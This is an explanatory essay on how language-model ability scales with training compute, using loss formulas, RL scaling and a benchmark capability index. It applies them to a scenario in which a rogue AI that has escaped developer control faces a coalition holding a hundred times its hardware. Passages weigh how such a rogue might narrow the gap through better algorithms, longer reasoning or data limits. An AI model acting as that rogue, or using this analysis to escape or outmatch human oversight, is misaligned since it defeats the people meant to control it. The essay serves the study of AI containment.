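# Logarithmic returns to training compute and what resource ratios imply for capability gaps

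## The question and the steps of the argument

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to data to relate an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Under these laws, performance keeps improving as training resources increase, but each further improvement requires a large multiple of the resources needed for the one before.

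That property matters for a scenario often discussed in AI safety. A rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of its developer or any lawful authority, gets hold of some computing hardware and uses it against human interests. A legitimate coalition of developers, governments and firms opposes it, with AI systems of their own and probably far more hardware. If the coalition has a hundred times as much hardware, how much more capable are its AI systems, and is that enough to contain the rogue AI?

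The hundredfold advantage is an illustration, but past language models give a sense of its size. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 70 times the computation of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. A hundredfold advantage is somewhat more than one GPT generation's worth of computation. Users easily noticed the difference between generations, though better algorithms also contributed to it.

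### Training, compute and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. After it predicts, an algorithm nudges the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction, which is called a gradient step. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, wrote on his blog Windows on Theory (2023) that models such as ChatGPT went through a trillion or more of these steps to learn next-token prediction, then fewer than a million to become helpful assistants. Over 99.9% of the arithmetic therefore went into prediction. That percentage is now out of date because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

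Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware, so it relates to FLOP as kilowatts do to kilowatt-hours. The resource ratio, R, is one side's training compute divided by the other's, so R = 100 in the running example. A rogue with a hundredth of the coalition's chips ends up with a hundredth of its training compute only if both sides train for the same length of time. If the rogue trained for a hundred times as long, it could reach the same total.

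Loss is the average penalty per token for predicting badly. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log p (with the natural logarithm). The penalty is almost zero when p is close to one, 0.69 when p is one half, and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Human text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce the loss below a certain floor, which is above zero. The loss above this floor is called the reducible loss, and more compute lowers it.

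### Linear, power-law and logarithmic growth

With linear growth, a hundred times the input gives a hundred times the output. A power law raises the input to a fixed power, so every tenfold increase in input *multiplies* the output by the same factor. With a logarithm, every tenfold increase in input *adds* the same amount to the output. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, so R = 100 is two orders of magnitude.

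| Input | Linear | Power law, exponent 0.5 | Power law, exponent 0.155 | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 2.9 | 3 |

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the exponent 0.155 for language models. In its formula, the reducible loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to that power, so the column shows the factor by which the loss has shrunk. A hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss roughly in half. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same ratio for error rates, with about 90 times the compute needed to halve a model's error rate.

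The last two columns look alike over three orders of magnitude, but at an input of a trillion the power law has reached 72 and the logarithm only 12. The two are closely related, because the logarithm of a power law is a straight line in the logarithm of the input: log(C^0.155) = 0.155 × log C. The same model and data therefore show a power law when we measure the loss itself and logarithmic returns when we count how many times it has halved.

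### The slogan

The popular version of all this comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, which is the compute spent on running a finished model. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, has given an example with round numbers: a model that costs $1 million might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 points. (The example cannot run on for long, since at $10 billion it reaches 100%.)

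When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose in nearly straight lines against the logarithm of training compute and against the logarithm of compute used to answer questions. OpenAI's caption accurately described this as smooth improvement, but a straight line on a logarithmic axis also means severely diminishing returns, as Ord pointed out. He added that computer scientists expect a brute-force method to produce linear gains from exponential increases in compute.

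Altman's slogan applies only to comparisons between similar models, so it doesn't cover a rogue with a better algorithm. Barak, who reviewed drafts of Altman's essay, had argued in his 2023 post that FLOP are a "local" unit of intelligence, good for ranking models that have the same general architecture and are trained according to current best practice.

Altman, the person most associated with the idea that "intelligence is the log of resources", adds the other qualification himself. He claims in the same essay that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". Even if value grows only exponentially with ability, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and a model's value rises as a power of compute. Depending on that power, a model trained with a hundred times the compute could be worth twice as much or a thousand times as much. Altman gave no measurement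 for his claim, which he offered as a reason for investment to keep growing exponentially, but he did not conclude that a lead in resources is worth little.

### From compute to containment

To get from a ratio of compute to a verdict on the rogue AI, an argument has to take four steps:

1. More training compute lowers a model's loss.
2. Lower loss raises its ability at tasks people care about.
3. A gap in ability changes who wins when two sides compete.
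4. The legitimate coalition holds the larger share of compute.

The step from compute to loss has the most evidence, and researchers have fitted formulas to it since 2020. The step from loss to ability is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues only "speculate" that most capabilities improve whenever loss does, and they allow that some may arrive in abrupt jumps. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers indirect support. It compares models from many developers statistically and attributes roughly three quarters or more of the performance of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to compute. That leaves some room for a clever developer or rogue to do better than its compute budget would predict.

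There is even less evidence on who wins, but one observation of Barak's bears directly on the running example. In 2023, on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers side by side, he saw small, well-tuned models compete fairly well with models that had at least ten times the parameters. By the usual rules for balancing model size and data, that corresponds to at least a hundred times the training compute, so a hundredfold gap did not produce lopsided results. But people judging chat answers are forgiving, and the leaderboard doesn't reward a model for finding an opponent's one critical weakness. Gundlach and colleagues make the same reservation about their own argument, noting that a small difference in performance can decide almost every contest, as it can in running races.

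Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. On those figures, the five companies would have more than a hundred times the compute of any rogue with less than about 0.7% of the total. But the chips they own are not necessarily free for defence. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and the coalition would have to divert hardware from its current uses.

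### One curve, two opposite conclusions

Optimists think logarithmic returns limit a rogue system. Its next fixed gain in ability takes ten times its current compute, and the one after that takes a hundred times. A system that starts with 1% of the coalition's hardware therefore cannot leave everyone else behind just by training bigger successors. Barak adds in a 2023 post that a malicious agent built on a widely available model has no automatic advantage in intelligence, because its opponents can build on the same model.

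He took the argument further in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025). He thinks the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its relative power. North Korea, for example, might well have ruled the world with its present arsenal 200 years ago, but today it is a pariah state. As a first approximation, he proposes measuring intelligence in units of compute and asking whether the share working for defenders dominates the share working for attackers. He concedes that the ratio needed for safety could change, since intelligence may help attack and defence unequally.

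This second argument treats returns to compute as linear, not logarithmic. In Barak's accounting, a hundred times the compute counts as a hundred times the defence. An optimist who assumes logarithmic returns for the rogue but linear returns for the coalition needs to explain the difference. One explanation is based on the number of copies each side can run, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

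Pessimists use the same curve to argue that the coalition's extra hardware gives it very little protection. If a hundredfold advantage only halves the reducible loss, the rogue's model is nearly as good as the best model its opponents have. Gundlach and colleagues, writing about competition between companies, concluded that even drastic differences in investment give only a modest edge in important capabilities. They also drew a safety implication, that if ordinary individuals can eventually afford near-frontier models, some of them can get help with designing bioweapons. Fogelson and colleagues add that some harms need only a fixed level of ability, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps towards a weapon. Once a poorer actor reaches that level, it makes little difference how much more capable the richer one is.

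The two camps agree about the curve but disagree about what a successful defence requires. Fogelson and colleagues consider a population of nearly equal AI systems. They see the spread of ability as alarming if a single misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, but possibly even protective if defence adds up across all the aligned systems. Which of these conditions holds depends on weapons, institutions and infrastructure, so no scaling law can settle it.

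### More copies and longer thinking

Compute is used to run models as well as to train them, and the returns to running them can be linear, since twice the hardware runs twice as many copies. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems no smarter than humans could still be a threat if they came to outnumber us and command more resources. The same reasoning favours the coalition when it has the hardware.

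Training a better model reduces the number of copies the same hardware can run. Under the standard recipe for training language models, a model about ten times as large gets a hundred times the training compute, and the compute needed to run a model rises roughly in proportion to its size. A coalition with a hundred times the rogue's hardware could therefore run either a hundred times as many copies of a model equal to the rogue's or about ten times as many copies of a better one.

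A model can also use more compute on a single problem by reasoning for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues rely on a hypothesis that the two kinds of compute trade off evenly, so that half the training compute with twice the thinking gives the same performance. If that held across two orders of magnitude, the rogue could match the coalition's answers by using a hundred times as much thinking compute on each one. With a hundredth of the hardware, it would then produce one answer for every ten thousand of the coalition's. The hypothesis probably does not hold over that range. Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing returns to extra thinking on long software tasks, and they leave a joint law for training and thinking to future work. This is a good reason for the four-step argument to follow the quality of the trained model from one step to the next, and to bring in copies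 and thinking time only where the coalition and the rogue meet.

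## How loss falls as training compute grows

Researchers write the link from compute to loss as a short formula:

L(C) = L0 + A·C^(−α)

Here L(C) is the loss a developer reaches with C FLOP of training compute, divided as well as possible between a larger model and more text. L0 is the floor, and A is a constant that depends on the data and the training method. The loss exponent, α, determines how quickly the reducible loss, L(C) − L0, shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use L0 = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155.

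Suppose the rogue trains its model with 10²³ FLOP and the coalition uses 10²⁵, about half of what GPT-4 took. The formula gives the following values, with two more budgets for comparison. The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
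| 10²³ | 0.29 | 1.99 | 13.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 1.90 | 14.9% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 1.84 | 15.8% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.07 | 1.77 | 17.0% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.70 | 18.3% |

The coalition's hundredfold advantage lowers the total loss by only about 7%. The two models are hard to tell apart on any single token, but the difference adds up over a passage of text, and Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how fast. With a loss gap of 0.15, an ideal observer who accepts a 5% chance of error would need about 18 tokens of human text to determine which model predicts it better.

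### Why there are two exponents

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the older exponent in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Plotted on two logarithmic axes, loss fell in a straight line as compute grew, and they fitted L = (K/C)^0.050, where L is loss, C is training compute and K is a constant. The formula has no minimum loss above zero. They wrote that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

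They also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text only as C^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) overturned that advice. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but with four times the text. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks, and the new scaling law became known by its name.

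The Chinchilla formula gives loss as L = L0 + P·N^(−a) + Q·D^(−b), where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and P and Q are constants. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses a = 0.336 and b = 0.283, which match the published results better than the rounded values in the original paper. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the developer has to find the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed product. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the resulting exponent on compute as α = ab/(a + b), which is 0.154 with these values. As a rough check, if N and D grow in step, each grows as the square root of compute, which halves both exponents to 0.168 and 0.142, and these average 0.155.

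Most of the difference between 0.05 and 0.155 comes from the floor, L0. Kaplan's exponent describes the total loss, while the Chinchilla exponent describes only the part above L0. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gives a total loss of 2.55, of which 0.85, or one third, is reducible. If that third shrinks with an exponent of 0.155, the total shrinks with an exponent of about 0.052, almost exactly what Kaplan and colleagues measured. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares the two laws directly and finds similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, but strong divergence outside that range.

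The disagreement about how to divide compute has a different cause, which is that Kaplan's team trained small models and did not count the parameters that store the vocabulary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models with the same sizes and the same way of counting parameters. The resulting split was close to Kaplan's 0.73, so the two studies are roughly consistent on this point.

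Older exponents still appear in arguments about compute. Gundlach and colleagues also consider an exponent of 0.057 for scaling before Chinchilla, which they apply to the reducible loss. A hundredfold increase in compute removes 21% of the loss with an exponent of 0.05, 23% with 0.057, and about half with 0.155.

For large models, the smaller exponent predicts the larger drop in loss, provided it applies to the total loss as Kaplan's team intended. Their formula gives a loss of 1.87 at 10²³ FLOP and 1.48 at 10²⁵, a drop of 0.38, while the newer formula gives a drop of 0.15. The two teams used different text, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but 1.48 is well below the newer floor of 1.7. To interpret an exponent, we therefore need to know whether it describes the total loss or only the loss above the floor.

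### Ord's Scaling Paradox

Ord based his argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* on the older law. He noticed that in Kaplan's chart, lowering the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. This is hard to see because the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude while the loss axis covers about half of one.

To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by a factor F such that F^α = 2, so F = 2^(1/α). With α = 0.05, F is 2²⁰, or about a million. With α = 0.057 it is about 190,000, and with α = 0.155 it is about 90. Ord defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so under the older law (α = 0.05) the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. He noted that exponents this high are very rare.

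AI progress was impressive despite this poor scaling. Ord argues that this was possible because AI companies had a great deal of room to increase their spending and expected even very expensive models to be worth the cost. Progress was therefore fast per year, though slow per unit of compute.

Compute must grow by a factor of a million to halve the whole loss, but by a factor of 90 to halve the part above the floor. Under the newer formula, no developer could halve a total loss of 1.99, because half of 1.99 is far below the floor of 1.7. Ord noticed that the curve for total loss in the Chinchilla chart bends on logarithmic axes, and he concluded that its scaling is even worse than a power law. The floor explains the bend. In Lu's version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a target loss L grows as (L − L0)^(−1/α), which becomes infinite at the floor, L0.

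The running example is already close to that limit. The coalition's hundredfold increase in compute lowered the total loss by 0.15. Another drop of 0.15 would take the loss to 1.69, just below the floor, so no amount of compute could achieve it.

### Why the curve is a power law

The formula is a fit to data and doesn't explain why loss falls this way. As one explanation, Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, which they call quanta. A quantum could be a rule of grammar or the ability to continue a numbered list. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) breaks the theory into three hypotheses: networks learn discrete skills that reduce loss, they learn the most useful ones first, and how often text calls for a skill falls as a power of the skill's rank.

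Suppose skills are ranked from most to least used, and the skill at rank k has a frequency proportional to k^(−z), with z somewhat above 1. A model that has learned the first n skills still predicts badly wherever the text calls for one of the others, so its reducible loss is proportional to their combined frequency. That sum is proportional to n^(−(z − 1)), so reducible loss falls as a power law in the number of skills learned.

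If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, then the number of skills n is proportional to the model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−(z − 1)). The Chinchilla size exponent of 0.336 then implies z = 1.336.

The exponent for data is smaller because rare skills take longer to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) derives that if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, learning n skills takes a number of training steps proportional to n^z, and the loss falls as the number of steps to the power −(z − 1)/z. With z = 1.336 the exponent is 0.25, reasonably close to the 0.283 of the Chinchilla fit for data. According to the paper, however, the assumption about learning time makes sense only for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. If a network instead learns skills one after another at an even pace, the exponent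 is z − 1.

Under this theory, halving the reducible loss takes about eight times as many skills, because 2^(1/0.336) is 7.9. On these assumptions, the hundredfold advantage gives the coalition's model about eight times as many skills as the rogue's, and every skill that only the coalition's model has is rarer than any the rogue's model has learned. The loss weights each skill by how often ordinary text requires it, so a rare skill that would matter greatly in a conflict, such as finding a flaw in unusual software, barely affects the loss. A model may also learn each skill abruptly, even though the average over all skills improves smoothly.

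Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy datasets they designed for the purpose. The evidence for real language models is weaker. They used the models' gradients (the adjustments training would make for each piece of text) to sort behaviour automatically into skills, and found "tentatively" that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law with the expected exponent.

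The main objection is that skills depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for typically treating skills as independent contributions that add up. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes evidence from partly trained language models, which learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. In that case, frequency alone does not determine the order in which a model learns skills. It might learn a rare skill early because other skills make it easy, or a common skill late because it has many prerequisites.

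The power law might also come from language itself. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) cites older studies in which uncertainty about the next token falls roughly as the length of the preceding text to the power −0.12, so each additional token of context helps less than the one before. This makes a power law in training less surprising, though it does not directly give the loss exponent.

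### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The formula so far describes pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction. For the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows, researchers usually measure the result by the share of test problems the model solves. Two formulas for that score have become common. The log-linear law is

S(C) = S0 + b·log(C/Cref)

where C is now the compute spent on RL, S0 is the score at a reference budget Cref, and b is the gain for each fixed multiple of compute. Like Amodei's example of coding tasks, it breaks down at 100%. The log-sigmoid law, which Khatri and colleagues introduced in 2025, levels off:

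S(C) = S0 + (Smax − S0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^k)

In this version S0 is the starting score, Smax is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steep the rise is.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the two laws to the first 200 training steps and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Within the fitted range, the curves were often almost identical. Beyond it, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the other model's scores began to level off, so the log-linear law overestimated them. Predictions held up well for mathematics and the average score but were less reliable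 for coding and planning.

They also offer an explanation for why both laws work. In their account, RL mostly changes how often a model chooses each of the problem-solving strategies it already has. The probability of choosing a valid strategy follows an S-shaped curve, and either formula closely approximates a limited stretch of such a curve. A test at twice the compute therefore gives little information about a hundredfold difference, which could easily take a model from the middle of the curve to its flat top.

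In October 2025, Ord used the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart to estimate how much RL compute it takes to match other ways of improving a model. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute spent thinking about each problem raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, or 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%.

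He then connected this to pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times the thinking compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Doubling the orders of magnitude means that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold for the same gain. By the same conversion, a hundredfold lead in RL compute alone would equal about a fivefold lead in pretraining compute.

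These figures are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the chart, the comparison relies heavily on one type of mathematics problem, and the conversion multiplies several uncertain estimates. Ord did check the RL slope against a later chart for o3, the successor to o1, in which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

Although RL scaled poorly, it was still worth scaling up because it started from a tiny base. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

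### What could change the exponent or end the trend

Better algorithms usually reduce the compute needed for a given result by a constant factor. Ord cites an estimate that they cut it by a factor of about three each year, and he argues that this doesn't change the scaling itself. In the formula, such progress lowers A and leaves α unchanged. A constant factor can still matter to a rogue that discovers it first, since a threefold improvement would shrink a hundredfold disadvantage to about 33-fold.

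Some recent work suggests that the exponent can change too. Ferbach and colleagues designed an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training) whose advantage over AdamW, a standard optimizer, grew as they scaled up their models. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, that changes to a model's architecture can raise the exponent. Their best design starts training with fewer layers and adds more partway through, on the theory that a network cannot use all of its depth early in training. A standard model needed 1.30 times as much compute as this design to reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰ FLOP. They then trained a larger model with eight times the compute of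 the largest run used in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than the curve predicted. They project that this ratio will reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, although this extrapolates almost four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run.

In the running example, if only the rogue used the method, its 10²³ FLOP would be equivalent to 1.8 to 2.7 times as much compute, and the coalition's lead would shrink from 100 to between about 37 and 56. If both used it, the hundredfold lead would reduce loss slightly more than before. The growth in the method's advantage between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP implies an exponent only about 4% higher, so a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by a factor of 2.10 instead of 2.04. Future methods could increase the exponent more.

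A shortage of data could weaken the trend sooner. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a hundred times the compute requires about ten times the text, and compute is growing much faster than the supply of high-quality text. Developers can reuse the same text, but a model learns less from repeated tokens than from new ones. Chen and colleagues simulated the shortage by training models on ten passes through a fixed set of 100 million tokens. For every design they tried, loss eventually rose as they made the model larger, because the larger models memorised the training text. Running the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters, delayed the problem and matched the best conventional result with 2.2 times less compute.

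A shortage of text would affect the coalition first, because the rogue's smaller model needs only about a tenth as much. The two models' losses would then be closer than the formula predicts, unless the coalition found other data.

The floor of 1.7, which describes how well any model can predict a fixed body of human text, could also stop being the relevant limit. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their analysis applies once models learn from RL or from data they generate themselves, because this training can teach skills that human text does not contain. A coalition with a hundred times the rogue's compute could generate and test far more of this material, and the pretraining formula cannot be used to estimate how much that would be worth.

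## What a tenfold increase buys in measured ability

The loss formula predicts how well a model guesses the next token, but people who use a model, or have to fight one, care about what it can do. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives an estimate of how much ability each tenfold increase in compute adds.

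### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

As compute grows by successive factors of ten, benchmark scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) draws on two 2024 studies that help to explain this pattern. David Owen found that scores roughly follow this S-shaped curve and that compute predicts them moderately well. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few underlying abilities account for much of the variation in scores, and that within some model families these abilities rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

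Suppose ability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, and most questions in a benchmark are of middling difficulty. A weak model can answer only a few easy questions, and ten times the compute adds a few more. Once its ability reaches the middling questions, each tenfold increase adds many correct answers. The score levels off when only the hardest questions remain. In the middle range, the score rises by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase, so Amodei's example of 20 points per tenfold increase can hold there.

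The S-curve in benchmark scores comes partly from how the tests are designed. Few people would publish a benchmark that current models already score near the top of, and test writers usually include a range of difficulty so that the test stays useful for a year or two. Scores would rise and then flatten whether AI was improving quickly or slowly, so an S-curve is weak evidence of logarithmic returns. How steeply scores rise with compute is more informative.

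Epoch AI measured how scores on two benchmarks change with training compute. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard science questions with four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a set of competition mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than chance, and above that level each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, each tenfold increase added about 17 points. The models in the data came out between June 2023 and October 2024, and the trends leave out many of the best ones, including o1, because their training compute is unknown.

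In the running example, the rogue's 10²³ FLOP would leave it guessing on GPQA Diamond. The coalition would score about 37%, because its 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times the level where scores start to rise. Real models of the period fit this fairly well: Mistral Large, with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 34%, and Llama 2-70B, with 8.1 × 10²³, scored 25%. If both sides were on the steep part of the curve, a hundredfold advantage would mean a lead of about 24 points on GPQA Diamond and 34 on MATH Level 5.

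Individual models stray a long way from these trends, especially in mathematics.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | MATH Level 5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | September 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |

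Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B used almost the same compute, yet their scores differ by 36 points. On the fitted trend, a gap that size corresponds to a 130-fold increase in compute. DeepSeek-V2.5 matched Llama 3.1-405B with about one twentieth of the compute. A hundredfold compute advantage therefore does not guarantee a higher score than a model whose training recipe is five months newer.

The slope also shows that little of the progress on this benchmark came from compute. If 17 points per tenfold increase is the steepest part of an S-curve, going from 21% to 81% would take roughly 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 81% fifteen months after GPT-4 scored 21%, and no developer scaled up compute that much in that time. Most of the gain came from better data and training methods, reinforcement learning, and longer reasoning before each answer.

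### Putting all the benchmarks on one scale

Each benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. A test that separates 2023 models from one another is too easy for 2026 models, and every 2023 model would have scored near zero on a test that separates 2026 models. To get around this, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, combined many benchmarks into a single capability index.

Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. The theory gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If two students sit different exams but both exams share questions with a third, the overlap is enough to place all the students on one scale. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were one large question and use a model's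 overall score:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Because the units are arbitrary, they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.

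The fit uses no information about compute or release dates. Ho and colleagues brought compute in afterwards, by plotting ability against the logarithm of training compute, and the points fell roughly along a straight line:

θ = k·ln(C) + b

The slope, k, is the gain in ability when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The intercept, b, measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Pooling all models would exaggerate k, because larger models also tend to be newer and have better algorithms. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe. They got 0.18 for Meta's original LLaMA models, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. The average was 0.168, compared with 0.22 when all the models were pooled.

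A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, and the hundredfold advantage adds 0.77, with a range of 0.55 to 0.92 across the three families. The logarithm is natural; base 10 would give 0.34 for the hundredfold advantage, less than half the correct value.

The table below gives the index scores of some well-known models. The last column shows how many times GPT-4's compute a developer would need to reach the same score using GPT-4's recipe, assuming k = 0.168. This multiple is a ratio of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data.

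| Model | Index score | Effective compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 18 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 57 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 225 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 520 |

A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would give a score of 2.37, a little above o1's. The gain is about three quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which most users would regard as a large gap. It equals about 17 months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. But the last column depends heavily on k. GPT-5 has about 190 times GPT-4's effective compute with the LLaMA 2 slope and about 6,300 times with the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

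The formula also gives the gain on any single benchmark as a change in the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 100^(s·k), which is about 2.2 for WinoGrande. If a rogue's model scored 70% there, a coalition model trained with 100 times the compute would score about 83%. The gain is larger on benchmarks with a steeper curve.

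Better algorithms and data can also close the gap. Ho and colleagues estimate that these improvements add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, which reduces the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the compute could match today's leading models in about two and a half years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range across the three families from no reduction to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on the index with about a fifth of the training compute.

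### How far to trust the index

Epoch AI publishes a version of this index on a different scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One of the original units is about 24 points, so the hundredfold advantage corresponds to about 18 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had the top score of 162 in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. A model 18 points behind it would score about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the field in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the original study's 0.55 units a year.

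We can roughly test the slope by combining these scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates. GPT-4 took about 26 times the compute of Llama 2-70B, which came out four months later, so the fitted slope predicts a gap of 13 points. The actual gap is 12.6 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 but only 8.4 for the June version, although the two versions probably had nearly the same training compute.

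The slope also seems to be flatter in newer families. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 15 points higher. Llama 3-70B took 11 times the compute of Llama 3-8B and scores only 6 points higher. Llama 3.1-405B took about five times the compute of Llama 3.1-70B and scores 3.5 points higher. On these figures, a hundredfold compute advantage could add between 10 and 30 points, equivalent to about nine months to two years of frontier progress.

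It is not clear why the newer families gain less. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low LLaMA 3.1 value and trust it less than the others. Small models may have improved more than large ones because developers learned to give them better data. More compute may also add less ability at higher levels, which would favor a rogue over the coalition. Three or four families are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the developers of the strongest models no longer publish their training compute.

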